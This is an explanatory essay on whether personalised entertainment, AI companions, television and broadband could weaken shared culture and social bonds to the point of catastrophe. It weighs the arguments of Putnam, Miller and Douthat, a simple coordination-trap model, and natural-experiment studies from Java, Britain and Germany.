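# Could Advanced Technology Weaken Shared Culture and Social Bonds to the Point of Catastrophe?

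## What is the worry, and what would make it a catastrophe?

Some writers on technology and society fear that personalised entertainment, virtual worlds and AI companions (AI systems that people use as friends, partners or confidants) will draw people away from one another and from their shared culture. The strong form of this fear is that societies could lose the ability to govern or sustain themselves. Versions of the fear are older than AI. In the 1990s, the political scientist Robert Putnam blamed television for part of a decline in American civic life.

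The feared future would feel comfortable to the people living in it, and nobody would have forced it on them. In one version, a forty-year-old woman in a mid-sized town works from home, and most of her colleagues are programs. Machines cook and deliver her dinner. In the evening she watches a series that software writes for her alone, so nobody else can discuss the plot with her. Then she talks for an hour with an AI companion that remembers every conversation and never tires of her. Her neighbours spend their evenings in much the same way, each with their own series and companion. The choir has closed for lack of altos, the football club has no one to mark the pitch, two town council seats have been empty since the last election, and the children on her street know hardly any of the same songs.

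*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild version of such a world, in which AI systems serve as coworkers, advisors, romantic partners and therapists and also supply people's news and entertainment, and calls this outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself". Whether it is bad, and how bad, depends on what the choir and the council did for the town and whether anything else can do it.

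### The terms, and how researchers measure them

Social cohesion is the degree to which members of a society trust one another, feel they belong together and are willing to cooperate. *Social Cohesion in International Comparison* (Delhey, Dragolov and Boehnke, 2023) reviews five instruments for comparing it across countries. The largest, the Bertelsmann Social Cohesion Radar, combines 58 indicators from surveys and official statistics for 34 Western countries. They cover three areas: relations between people (their networks, trust in others generally and acceptance of different ways of life), ties to the society as a whole (such as identification with it, trust in its institutions and a sense that it is fair), and the common good (help for others, respect for rules and work in the community). The Afrobarometer index uses five survey indicators and concentrates on relations within and between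 ethnic groups. A country could fall on one index and hold steady on another, so anyone who reports a fall in cohesion should say which part of it fell.

Surveys measure trust more directly than any other component. Respondents usually choose between saying that most people can be trusted and saying that one cannot be too careful in dealing with people.

Social capital means the networks, norms and trust that "facilitate coordination and cooperation for mutual benefit", according to Putnam's 1995 definition, quoted in Brookings' *Feeling good or doing good?*. Bonding ties link similar people, such as relatives, close friends or members of one congregation. Bridging ties link people who differ, such as a surgeon and a plasterer who play for the same club. Researchers count memberships, volunteering and attendance at meetings. Membership counts can mislead, because a person can join a large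 campaigning organisation by paying a fee and never meet another member. They also cannot replace surveys of trust, since the National Research Council's *Civic Engagement and Social Cohesion* (2014) raises the possibility that norms of trust account for some outcomes and networks for others.

Shared culture is the beliefs, practices, stories and media that members of a society have in common and pass on. It is harder to measure, but researchers can ask how many people saw the same programme or read the same news, or how closely survey answers about values agree. Delhey and colleagues exclude agreement on values from their concept of cohesion, along with wealth and political rights. Under their definition, members of a society could trust one another and cooperate well while sharing few stories or beliefs, so the claim that losing common stories must weaken cohesion needs evidence.

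Two further terms describe what might replace shared life. Individualised consumption is entertainment, information and services chosen or made for one person, who uses them alone. In a virtual life, digital settings and characters take up much of the time a person once spent with people face to face. Researchers call it displacement when a new activity takes time or attention from an older one. They measure it mainly with time-use diaries, in which people record what they did during a day and often who was with them. Diaries from successive years can show whether time on a new medium grew as time with friends shrank, or whether it came from sleep or an older medium, but they record little about how valuable the time with friends was.

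### From social harm to catastrophe

Much of the disagreement about weak social bonds arises because people use "catastrophe" for outcomes of very different sizes, which need to be separated into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example | What weaker bonds would have to do to belong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary social harm | Many people are worse off, but their society goes on working | A town's clubs close and its older residents grow lonelier | Make lives lonelier or duller |
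| Catastrophic risk | The chance of harm on the scale of a whole civilisation | A severe global pandemic | Threaten the ability of many societies at once to feed, defend or govern themselves |
| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential | A totalitarian regime that takes over the world and never falls | Bring about such a failure and also close off recovery |
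| Risk factor | A condition that makes other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive, without being one itself | Hostility between great powers, which hampers joint work against pandemics | Leave societies less able to prevent or withstand a disaster with another cause |

Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) defines global catastrophic risk by events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" and reserves "existential risk" for human extinction. Under the second definition, a loss of fellowship or common culture would qualify only if people died out as a result. Philosophers generally use "existential risk" more broadly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, includes any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, and Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* did much to popularize the idea, speaks of the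 destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

On the wider definition, whether a collapse counts as an existential catastrophe depends mostly on whether it is permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which introduced the modern concept, sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. It includes a case close to this one, a stifling cultural or religious "dark age" that covers the entire world, and classes it as endurable, alongside global recessions, provided it passes. Ord made the same point on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in *How can we save the world?* (2021), describing an existential catastrophe as one from which "there's no way back". Even a dreadful century of empty clubs and failing governments would fall outside the category if people then rebuilt what they had lost.

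The bar is high, but it does not require a sudden event. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* argues that humanity could lose its potential slowly, or without anyone noticing. It borrows Ord's comparison to parents who decide not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may fix a terrible outcome for the child's later life. Bostrom and Ord each describe types of lasting failure in which people live on, sometimes in worlds they have chosen. So the fact that life is gentle in the town from the opening picture does not by itself rule out the gravest category.

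The category of existential catastrophe is hard to apply. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a worldwide totalitarian takeover that seems almost certain to be permanent. If the test is what actually happens, observers just after the takeover cannot know that they have witnessed an existential catastrophe, because the regime may yet fall. Greaves finds this test reasonable but worries that it may let in trivial acts. Helping a stranger across the road would count if, through an unforeseeable chain of events, it led to a permanent tyranny a century later. To exclude such acts, she suggests that it may be more natural to use expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. An event would then qualify if it lowered the expected value of humanity's future by enough. Calling a decline in social bonds existential likewise requires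 a forecast about whether they will recover, and observers would be even less sure what they were seeing than observers of the takeover, because there may be no single event from which to start counting.

### The argument in four claims

The case for catastrophe rests on a chain of claims, and writers seldom state all of them.

1. Technology displaces shared life.
2. The loss weakens cooperation or the passing on of culture.
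3. The weakening does damage on the scale of a civilisation.
4. The damage lasts because nothing corrects it.

A popular technology displaces social contact or shared culture only if the hours people spend on it come out of time with other people, or out of attention to things that many people followed together. A widower who talks to an AI companion on evenings he would have spent alone has given up no company for it, and a teenager who swaps one solitary game for another has changed little that matters to the argument.

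The claim that displacement weakens cooperation is easy to make true by definition. Delhey and colleagues count social networks and community engagement as parts of cohesion, so closing clubs lowers the score on an index like the Radar whatever happens next. For the argument to hold, neighbours who no longer sing together must also become less willing to pay taxes, keep agreements, serve on juries or help in a flood. The loss of the choir must also cause that change, and it may not if choirs simply attract people who are already trusting. A critic would also have to rebut a second route in the claim, through the passing on of culture, in which children fail to pick up skills, norms or loyalties that adults once taught them in company.

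Even if social bonds weakened, a state might run tolerably for a long time on courts, police, markets and professional armies, which let strangers cooperate without much affection. For the damage to reach a whole civilisation rather than one country, the same technology would have to weaken many societies at once, including those that now restrict it, or the failure of a few would have to bring down the rest.

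The claim that the damage would last is the hardest to support, because it could be corrected in many ways. People may tire of artificial company. Parents may organise, legislatures may regulate, and religious communities that keep their young people away from the technology may grow while others shrink. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises recent accounts of slow disaster from AI, including those by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they leave out conflict and organised opposition, which could change the outcome. His objection bears on whether a society would keep declining unopposed, and he expects that the conflict itself may be severe.

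The argument for the strong conclusion needs all four claims, so a critic can defeat it by refuting any one of them, though the conclusion might still be true for some other reason. The probability that all four are true is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at about 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

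A weaker conclusion, that weak bonds are an existential risk factor, survives more of these attacks. EA Forum's *existential risk factor*, following Ord, defines the term as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. The argument needs three premises: that technology displaces shared life, that some cooperation or some of what culture passes on is lost, and, more modestly, that this loss makes another disaster more likely or harder to survive. A distrustful public that will not follow quarantine rules in a pandemic would be enough. The damage need not be permanent or reach the scale of a civilisation on its own, as long as it is present when the pandemic comes. But evidence that technology displaces little shared life would undercut both this conclusion and the stronger one.

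The weaker conclusion could still matter a great deal, because even a small effect on a large risk deserves attention. On the same podcast, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance from all natural hazards together at about one in 10,000. If weak social bonds raised the total risk by a tenth, an arbitrary figure used for illustration, they would add more than one and a half percentage points, over a hundred times the risk from all natural hazards.

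### Isolation, fragmentation and loss of control

People who worry about the town in the opening picture may be worried about any of three things. The first is isolation, in which residents spend too little time with other people. The second is fragmentation, in which members of a society come to have less culture in common. The third is loss of human control over culture, in which people no longer have much say in which stories, ideas and customs spread. An AI companion raises all three worries, which helps explain why writers run them together. Its user spends an evening with it, hearing jokes and stories that no neighbour knows, from a system that the user did not design and cannot inspect.

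Isolation and fragmentation can occur separately. Millions of people who watch the same broadcast, each alone at home, are isolated without being fragmented. Their culture may even become homogenised, with its products and opinions growing more alike. The reverse happens when close-knit sects or fan communities meet every week but share almost nothing with outsiders. Their members have strong bonding ties within the group and few bridging ties beyond it. A remedy for one problem may therefore leave the other in place. A national broadcaster with a hit series would give people something in common without bringing them together in person.

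Loss of control concerns cultural selection, the process by which some ideas and practices spread and others die out. Until now, people have created ideas and practices, chosen among them and passed them on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could gradually replace human thought at every one of these steps. They treat this as one part of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over human roles. They compare the possible result to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and connections between tribes are in some ways livelier than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

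By that comparison, a culture could be sociable and widely shared while its members had no power over its direction. This loss of power would not show up in time-use diaries or counts of club members. The worry also does not depend on technology displacing shared life. A choir could be full every Thursday and still be singing songs that machines wrote and other machines chose.

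## Why would people choose substitutes that leave their society worse off?

The residents of the imagined town stay at home by choice, so anyone who calls the result a loss has to explain why they would choose it. Geoffrey Miller and Ross Douthat both argue that people misjudge, choosing things that feel like company or achievement and ending up with less of both. But the loss could also happen without any mistake. Because an activity such as a choir is only worth joining if other people turn up, each resident may do what is best for her given what the rest are doing, and most may still end up with less than they had.

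### Fake fitness and silent aliens

Miller (2006), an evolutionary psychologist, argues in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* that people make this mistake because the minds natural selection produces cannot track their own biological fitness, meaning their success at surviving and leaving descendants. They rely instead on cues that accompanied fitness in the past, such as the taste of rich food or the look of a healthy mate. Technology can supply these cues without the things they used to signal. A sweet drink with no nutrients costs much less than fresh juice, and watching a sitcom such as *Friends* takes far less effort than maintaining real friendships.

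Miller grants that technology does a fair job of improving real fitness, but he claims that it is better at faking the cues of fitness, and that the fakes improve much faster than people's resistance to them. As a result, he argues, time, money and talent drift towards the fakes. He complains that MIT graduates apply to design computer games when they could be building rockets. He sees the same drift in invention. Around 1900 most inventors worked on physical things such as cars and vacuum cleaners, whereas by 2005 the companies with the most patents were usually electronics firms such as IBM, Canon and Sony. This is weak evidence, since those firms also made office printers and chips for factory machinery, and patent counts do not show what people did with the inventions.

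He then applies the argument to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why, if intelligent life is common in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, nobody has met any. A species that kept expanding could settle the whole galaxy in a few million years. During the Cold War, some people answered that technological species blow themselves up. Miller answers that they "get addicted to computer games". They stop sending signals and building ships, they put more into their pleasures and less into their children, and most of them gradually die out. He calls the pull of these pleasures the Great Temptation and suspects that every intelligent species faces it.

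Miller does not expect everyone to give in. People differ in self-control and conscientiousness, partly for heritable reasons, so family lines that resist should last longer, and their dislike of virtual entertainment, drugs and contraception should spread. He names Christian and Muslim fundamentalists and anti-consumerist activists as people who already live this way, and predicts that these "practical-minded breeders will inherit the earth".

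That prediction fits badly with his account of the aliens. If disciplined survivors inherit a planet, they have the temperament to build starships, and a few million years is short compared with the life of a galaxy. To explain why we have not detected aliens, Miller would have to add that such survivors hardly ever appear, or that they have not had time to spread. He also mentions a simpler possibility, that intelligent life is rare to begin with, in which case the lack of detections is no evidence about computer games. For Earth, the prediction makes his story less final than it first looks, because a population that shrinks and then grows again from its most disciplined members has suffered a loss that would count as endurable in Bostrom's scheme.

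Fitness is also a poor measure of whether people are worse off. A woman who reads novels and has one child instead of four has lower fitness, but she may have exactly the life she wants. The loss in Miller's argument is clearest when people want the real thing and settle for the cue, like a lonely man who spends his evenings watching a sitcom. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment raises the separate question of whether someone completely satisfied by fakes would still be missing something.

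### Substitution, distraction and obsolescence

Ross Douthat, a Catholic conservative and New York Times columnist, made a related case in April 2025 that depends less on biology. *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive* compares the digital age to an evolutionary bottleneck, a period of pressure that only some populations get through. He thinks the losses this time could include art forms, churches, small languages and whole nations, and that much of the loss will seem voluntary. He describes three steps.

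The first step is substitution, in which dating apps replace bars and churches as places to meet a partner, messages replace time spent with friends, and small screens replace the cinema. Douthat accepts that some substitutes are good, such as remote work, which can benefit family life. But he considers many of them inferior to what they replace. He thinks online friendships are thinner and online dating is less successful at pairing people off than the older ways were.

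He attributes the success of inferior products to distraction. They are quicker to reach, more addictive and less frightening than the better alternatives. Swiping through profiles is less likely to produce a spouse than flirting in person, but it feels much easier. People keep returning to such products even though they get less out of them, and the next generation learns less of older skills such as holding a long conversation or reading a book without interruption. Someone who never learned to approach a stranger at a party then has more reason to stay with the app.

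These two steps make ordinary local life seem obsolete. After enough hours online, a mayor's race seems trivial beside a presidential election, and people give distant celebrities the attention they once gave their neighbours. Douthat thinks this leaves people in provincial Italy or rural Japan wondering why they should build a future there, and he connects it to falling birth rates.

He argues that AI will strengthen every step. Software colleagues and AI girlfriends and boyfriends add to the things that have substitutes. Generated entertainment never runs out, so there is more to distract people. And if machines come to do much of what people do, it will be harder to overcome the feeling that humans are superfluous.

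The essay supports all this with examples and few measurements, and the judgement that the substitutes are worse is mostly Douthat's own. He was more cautious about causes in an interview that month, Reason's *Ross Douthat* (2025), where he said that technology speeds up tendencies a culture already has. Distrust of American institutions, for instance, has been growing since the 1960s. He also expected a good deal of adaptation. He thought some families would use home delivery and remote work to live well in the suburbs, while other people would stop seeing anyone once the local bar had closed. When his interviewers raised the libertarian objection that people have freely chosen all this, he replied that surveys show many people still want marriage and children and are not getting them. That reply is important for his case because he measures the loss by what people themselves want, which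 Miller does not do when he appeals to fitness.

In *Tools and Trees*, the humanities scholar Hollis Robbins doubts that the shift is new. Robbins points out that people have moved between symbols and things since the invention of language, and that schools have long rewarded children for it. A standard test question asks which of "axe, hammer, saw, tree" does not belong. To answer "tree", a child has to ignore almost everything about the real objects except their category. When the psychologist Alexander Luria put a similar question to non-literate villagers in the Soviet Union in the 1930s, they reasoned from the situation, asking what a person would need for a job such as fetching firewood. Luria concluded that people have to learn to sort objects by abstract category.

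Robbins's history is a good answer to the claim that time spent among symbols is harmful in itself. But Douthat objects to how people spend their evenings, and test questions never took the place of dinner with friends. Robbins thinks the danger lies in forgetting to return regularly from abstraction to embodied life, which is close to what Douthat fears.

*Culture Isn't Dying. You're Just Not Looking Hard Enough*, an article in the student publication Politics at NYU, accuses Douthat of denying human agency by treating technology as a force that acts by itself and gives people no say in how they use it. This is unfair, since his essay ends by urging people to have the child, found the school and support the local theatre. The article is more convincing when it argues that people are already exercising their agency and that culture is changing form, not dying. Its examples are a six-hour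 rave in a German church and BookTok, the corner of TikTok where young people recommend novels to one another. Someone who leaves a choir for a rave still gathers with other people. But agency is a weaker defence when people leave for a screen, because their free and sensible choices can add up to a result that most of them would have voted against.

### How a gathering can empty without anyone making a mistake

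A small model shows how this can happen. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no study.

A town holds a weekly gathering. Attending is worth 10 times the share of residents who attend, so a full hall is worth 10 to each person there and a half-full hall is worth 5. Staying at home is worth *h*, which stands for the general quality of what home has to offer, plus a personal amount that varies between residents and is spread evenly from 0 to 4. Each week people look at the last turnout and choose whichever option is worth more to them. If the last turnout was a share *s* of the town, the people who attend this week are those whose personal amount is below 10*s* − *h*. The new turnout is therefore

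(10*s* − *h*) / 4,

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1.

At *h* = 3, an evening at home is worth between 3 and 7, so everyone attends and gets 10. Home entertainment can improve up to *h* = 6 and everyone will still attend, because even the person who most enjoys staying home would get no more than 10 by doing so. Suppose a new product raises *h* to 6.4.

| Week | Share attending | Value of attending | Average value across the town |
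|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 90% | 9 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 65% | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.25 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 | 8.4 |

In the first week, the tenth of the town who now value staying home at more than 10 stop coming to the hall. They gain an average of 0.2 each. Everyone who still attends loses 1 point because the hall is less full, and those who left have no reason to take that loss into account. With attendance worth only 9, another quarter of the town now prefers to stay home, which lowers the value again for the rest. By the fourth week nobody comes. The average value per resident has fallen from 10 to 8.4, and only the tenth who left first are better off.

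If a council banned the new product and did nothing else, the hall would stay empty and residents would be worse off than they were with the product. With *h* back at 3, anyone who went to the hall alone would get almost nothing, so people would stay at home with an average of 5, half of what they had at the start. The gathering restarts only if more than half the town comes back at once. If 55 per cent return, attendance rises over the following weeks to 62.5 per cent, then 81 per cent, then 100 per cent, but if 45 per cent return, it falls to 37.5 per cent, then 19 per cent, then zero.

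Economists have found the same trap in fuller models. In *Online Networks, Social Interaction and Segregation* (Antoci, Sabatini and Sarracino, 2016), people can meet only face to face, combine meetings with online social networks, or withdraw from social life entirely. Withdrawal always gives a fixed payoff, α. A sociable person spends a share *l* of her time on company and the rest on work or private activities, so if nobody else is sociable she gets only (1 − *l*)α, which is less than α. Once everyone has withdrawn, no one gains by being the first to socialize again. Antoci and colleagues call this state a social poverty trap. In their model, online networks can keep a society from reaching the best outcome, which for some parameter values is everyone meeting in person, but they can also keep it out of the trap by helping busy people keep their friends.

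An AI companion may lack that second effect. In the town example, it raises *h* for its user but brings nobody to the hall. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) notes that when users give their attention to a companion, the people around them also lose chances for support and shared experience.

### When the change is a gain

With the hall empty, the average resident gets *h* + 2, which equals the old value of 10 when *h* is 8. The gathering ends whenever *h* is above 6, but the average resident is worse off only if *h* is below 8. Above 8, which is the optimist's case, the average resident gains. At *h* = 9 the average is 11, although the quarter of residents who get the least from being at home are still worse off than before. Nobody loses once *h* reaches 10. Because the gathering ends whether the average resident gains or loses, attendance alone cannot show whether a town has suffered.

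The economist Tyler Cowen, who answered Douthat in *The Free Press*, places himself well above that line. Stock (2025) quotes his description of the contacts he has made online as "the perfect people for me". He would choose thinner relationships with them over hugs and beers with people "in the 87th percentile for me", according to Samuel James in WORLD's *Is digital resistance worth it?*. This is a strong point for anyone with unusual interests or an unwelcoming home town. The contacts are real people, so part of shared life has moved elsewhere rather than vanished. The argument is weaker for a neighbour with common tastes, who was happy with less closely matched friends and has now lost Cowen's company.

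James grants that the gains are real, but he thinks that picking out perfect people turns us inward, and he bases his own case for embodied life on Christian belief. The philosopher Kathleen Stock rejects the comparison altogether. She holds that time with friends in person is a different good from online contact, so better online contact cannot make up for losing it. If she is right, a single number like *h* cannot express what the town gave up. She also observes that friendships need cafes, pubs and clubs, which depend on other people using them, as the hall does.

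The break-even point would also move if the gathering did some good beyond the pleasure of attending. Suppose a full hall gave every resident a further 2 points because people who know each other help out in a flood. Nobody's choice would change, since a resident gets the help whether or not she attends. But the average person would lose from the change until *h* reached 10. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about how much of this wider benefit real gatherings provide.

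People's behaviour does not reliably show which side of the line they are on. In the emptied town everyone prefers to stay at home, even at *h* = 3, though all of them would be happier in a full hall. Someone whose tastes have not changed may buy a home cinema because her friends no longer go out to films. *The ecology of social interactions in online and offline environments* (Antoci, Delfino and colleagues, 2016) applies the economist Fred Hirsch's idea of such "defensive" spending. A researcher who wants to detect the trap has to ask people what they would pay to change everyone's behaviour at once.

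In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a dollar value on giving up social media apps. The students knew that the researchers might act on their answers with real money. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it, and $39 if the other participants at their university were also getting offers to quit. But they would have paid $24 on average to switch the app off for all the participants there, including themselves, and 60 per cent would have paid something. Including students who did not use TikTok raised the average payment to $43, so the app was also making non-users worse off. The result for Instagram was weaker. Users wanted $47 to quit alone and would have paid $6 to remove it for everyone, and 46 per cent would have paid something.

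This is good evidence that people can use a product heavily and still wish it did not exist, at least among students, but how many feel this way is unclear. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked TikTok users directly, only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it, well below the 60 per cent implied by the monetary measure. The mechanism also differs from the one in the town. Fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying on the platforms, but someone who skips a series that software writes for them alone does not miss anything others are watching. Personalised entertainment would have to cause harm by drawing people away from other places.

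### Do real gatherings empty this way?

Some evidence supports the model's assumption that company is worth more when more people are available for it. Jenkins and Osberg, in *Nobody to Play With?*, studied British working couples in the 1990s and estimated that people's readiness to join group activities depended on whether suitable companions were free. The speed and completeness of the collapse in the model are more doubtful.

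The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar case, a "dying seminar" that most members would attend if enough others did. Semeshenko, Garapin and colleagues, in *Coordination and self-organization in social systems*, turned it into a laboratory game for groups of 16. Each player had a threshold, the turnout that would make attending worthwhile. Attending paid 200 units if turnout reached that threshold and nothing otherwise, while staying away always paid 50. When players knew one another's thresholds and could watch decisions as they happened, all 16 were attending by the second of 15 rounds, though attendance dipped a few times later. Players who saw only past turnout also reached full attendance, but more slowly. Even when players learned only their own earnings, no seminar died out completely.

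People in these groups took chances that the residents in the model, who consider only last week, never take. That is encouraging for anyone trying to restart a gathering. But a successful seminar paid four times as much as staying away, and the experimenters never raised the reward for staying away. The game is therefore a poor test of what happens when the substitute is nearly as good as what it replaces.

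Many American states once had "blue laws" that kept shops closed on Sundays. When a state repealed them, churches faced new competition for the same hours. Religious attendance fell by about 5 per cent on average, and about 15 per cent of weekly churchgoers began to go less regularly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Maybe 'blue laws' weren't so bad*. Gruber and Hungerman's *The Church vs the Mall* also found more drinking and drug use among the religious people affected, and no comparable fall in membership of secular organisations. So a better alternative did draw some people away from a weekly gathering, with some harm to them, but most churchgoers kept attending.

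One likely reason is that the model leaves out people who go to church whoever else is there. If 40 per cent of the town always attend and the rest behave as before, a rise to *h* = 6.4 reduces attendance only to 40 per cent. If *h* later returns to 3, attendance recovers within three weeks without any campaign, rising from 40 per cent to 55, then 77.5, then 100. At that level of *h*, any committed group larger than 30 per cent of the town is enough to bring everyone back, whereas a group of 20 per cent would go on meeting by itself. Douthat's call to deliberately keep up the things one loves therefore makes sense as more than private advice, since the people who still come to a shrinking choir also make it possible for others to return.

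## Did television and the internet weaken civic life?

Television competes with clubs, choirs and committees every evening, and Robert Putnam thought it explained a good part of why Americans had stopped going to them. His book *Bowling Alone* (2000), which grew out of a 1995 essay, gathered evidence that Americans were voting less, attending fewer public meetings, sitting on fewer committees and doing less work for political parties. Trade unions, parent-teacher associations, fraternal lodges and the Red Cross had lost members or volunteers. The title refers to a change in bowling between 1980 and 1993, when the number of players rose by 10 per cent but the number playing in leagues fell by 40 per cent. People who bowl with old friends still have company, but they miss the weekly talk with team-mates they would not otherwise have met.

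Putnam estimated that about half of the decline since 1965 came from generational change, as less active generations replaced an active one. He attributed 25 per cent to electronic entertainment, above all television, 10 per cent to pressure of work and two-career families, and 10 per cent to suburbs and commuting. These shares add up to 95 per cent, but he thought television and generational change overlapped by 10 to 15 points, which leaves 15 to 20 per cent unexplained.

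Generational change, the largest item in that list, is hardly a cause. It identifies which Americans took part less, but doesn't explain why people born in 1955 joined fewer things than people born in 1925. Television's true share could be well above a quarter if growing up with it formed their habits, or lower if they had other reasons. Putnam also had little causal evidence. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, points out that Putnam relied on a single study for the causal link, which followed the arrival of television in three isolated Canadian communities in the 1970s.

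Some critics doubted that civic life had declined much. The journalist Nicholas Lemann argued that civic activity had moved elsewhere, since youth soccer leagues were growing while bowling leagues shrank. Putnam discounted growth in organisations whose members only pay a fee, but soccer parents do meet. Counts of older organisations therefore probably overstate the loss. Falling voter turnout and emptier public meetings are harder to explain this way.

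The sociologist Barry Wellman described a different change of form, which he called networked individualism. In his account, people have moved from groups, where everyone knows everyone, to personal networks that each person assembles, often over long distances. This could explain why memberships fell without people becoming friendless. It is less reassuring for the town in the opening picture, because residents' friends in other towns will not stand for its council or mark its football pitch.

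Another critic, Everett Carll Ladd, complained that Putnam had ignored the Middletown studies, in which researchers in the 1920s voiced much the same fears about radio. If those fears were a false alarm, that would not prove Putnam wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for more evidence than two trends that happened at the same time. Lemann also noticed a tension with Putnam's previous book, *Making Democracy Work*, which treated civic traditions as extremely durable. Traditions that durable should not have collapsed in thirty years. If they can collapse that fast, perhaps they can also recover that fast, which would count against such a loss being permanent.

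### Television in Javanese villages

Comparing heavy viewers with light viewers cannot show how television affects civic life, because people may watch more where there is little else to do, as in a village whose head never organises anything. Researchers need to find people who watch more for a reason unrelated to how sociable their village already was. Economists call a situation that creates such a reason by chance a natural experiment.

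Benjamin Olken, an economist at MIT, studied television's effect on civic life in the mountains of East and Central Java, where a ridge can block the signal to one village and leave a nearby one with good reception. In 2003 and 2004 his team surveyed about 600 villages. They asked the head of each hamlet to list every group in it, and asked more than 4,000 adults what they had taken part in over the previous three months. An average village had 179 groups, about one for every 15 adults, including Koran study circles, neighbourhood associations and savings clubs.

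Olken compared villages within the same district and adjusted for altitude, distance from towns and many other differences. For each extra television channel a village could receive, its people spent another 14 minutes a day on television and radio, a rise of about 8 per cent. Villages with good television reception usually have good radio reception too, so he could not separate their effects.

Each extra television channel was associated with about 7 per cent fewer groups in the village and, by the hamlet heads' account, 11 per cent lower attendance at meetings. Villagers themselves reported a smaller drop, of about 4 per cent in the number of kinds of activity. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and voluntary work parties declined most. Groups that ran a savings club fell by about 14 per cent, which may have left people with less money as well as less company, while religious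 groups showed no clear change. Villagers do not seem to have replaced meetings with watching television at friends' homes, since visits between households also fell, if they changed at all.

The share of people who said that people in general can be trusted was also 3.6 percentage points lower for each extra channel, against an average of only 25 per cent. Trust in immediate neighbours hardly changed. Having less free time would not by itself make people more suspicious, so Olken thinks that broadcasting changed people's attitudes as well as how they spent their time.

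The mountains were an imperfect experiment because, in the full sample, places that already had a social welfare group in 1990 tended to receive fewer channels. This pattern was no longer statistically significant (it could easily have been chance) once Olken left out two unusual subdistricts. He therefore ran a second test, using the spread of private television across rural Indonesia after 1993. Participation fell more in places that gained more channels, and each new channel lowered the chance that a person had taken part in any organisation in the past three months by 2.4 percentage points.

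These findings support Putnam, but Olken's evidence does not support Putnam's further claim that places with less social capital are worse governed. Every village in the survey was building a road with public money, and the builders had to account for their spending at open meetings. Olken's staff attended these meetings, and his engineers later took samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. Each extra channel reduced attendance by about 3 per cent, but just as many people spoke, and they brought up corruption about as often. The engineers did not find more money missing in villages with more channels, and on most measures they found less.

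This is one of the few direct tests of the second claim in the argument for catastrophe, that thinner participation damages cooperation, and no damage appeared. The test is narrow, however. The roads came with a World Bank loan, compulsory public meetings and, in some villages, outside auditors, all of which could have kept officials honest when their neighbours stayed at home. Olken warns that television might also have affected village government in other ways that hid the harm. And attendance at meetings fell only a little, so the result does not show what would happen if meetings stopped altogether.

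### Broadband in Britain and Germany

When engineers laid out Britain's telephone network in the 1930s, a house's distance from its local exchange did not matter, because a voice carries well over copper wire. Early broadband, however, lost roughly half its speed over the first two kilometres of copper. In the 2000s, houses near an exchange therefore got fast internet and houses further out got slow service or none, for reasons unrelated to the people living in them.

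Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and social capital*, matched these distances to surveys that had interviewed the same people year after year. Fewer than one British household in five had broadband in 2004, and nearly four in five had it by 2010, so they took 2005 as the dividing line. With data on almost 20,000 people up to 2017, they estimated an equation that in simplified form reads:

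participation = γ × (distance from the exchange × after 2005) + other terms

The other terms control for each person's usual level of participation, nationwide changes in a given year, steady local trends, and changes in the person's income, work and household. The coefficient γ then measures how much better people with slow connections kept up their activities than people with fast ones. For belonging to or taking part in any organisation, γ was 0.71 percentage points per kilometre.

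Living 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange, a typical difference (one standard deviation), lowered the chance of taking part by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 28 per cent. Geraci and colleagues report this as a relative fall of 4.7 per cent and calculate that it affected about 450,000 people. The fall was 7.8 per cent for voluntary, environmental and scouting groups together. It was 19 per cent for political parties, but fewer than 3 per cent of people belonged to one, so the drop was about half a percentage point. Before 2005, distance from the exchange made no detectable difference to how people's participation changed, which is good evidence that broadband caused the fall.

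Geraci and colleagues found no significant change, however, in how often people met friends, talked to neighbours or went to the cinema, or in whether they thought most people could be trusted. But their survey data on these questions end in 2008, before most Britons used social media.

Geraci and colleagues conclude that broadband displaced bridging ties but not bonding ones. These labels only roughly match the data, because the surveys recorded whether people belonged to a union or party, but not whether they differed from their fellow members. A safer conclusion is that some people dropped organised activities but kept their friends.

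The German evidence points the other way. In the 1990s the state telephone company laid optical cable in 213 areas of the former East Germany. The cable proved incompatible with DSL, which later carried most German broadband, so the 11 per cent of East German households in those areas had trouble getting fast internet for years. *Surfing Alone?*, by Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, used this mistake to test whether people with better broadband access withdrew from social life.

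They found no sign of it. Their index combined people's interest in politics with how often they went to the theatre or cinema, saw friends and relatives, volunteered and took part in politics. Between 2001 and 2008, people in the areas with the wrong cable fell behind on this index by 11 per cent of a standard deviation. They were only 8 percentage points less likely to have broadband, so if broadband explains the gap, the effect of having it must be many times larger. Bauernschuster and colleagues estimate it at 1.3 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above 90 per cent of the population.

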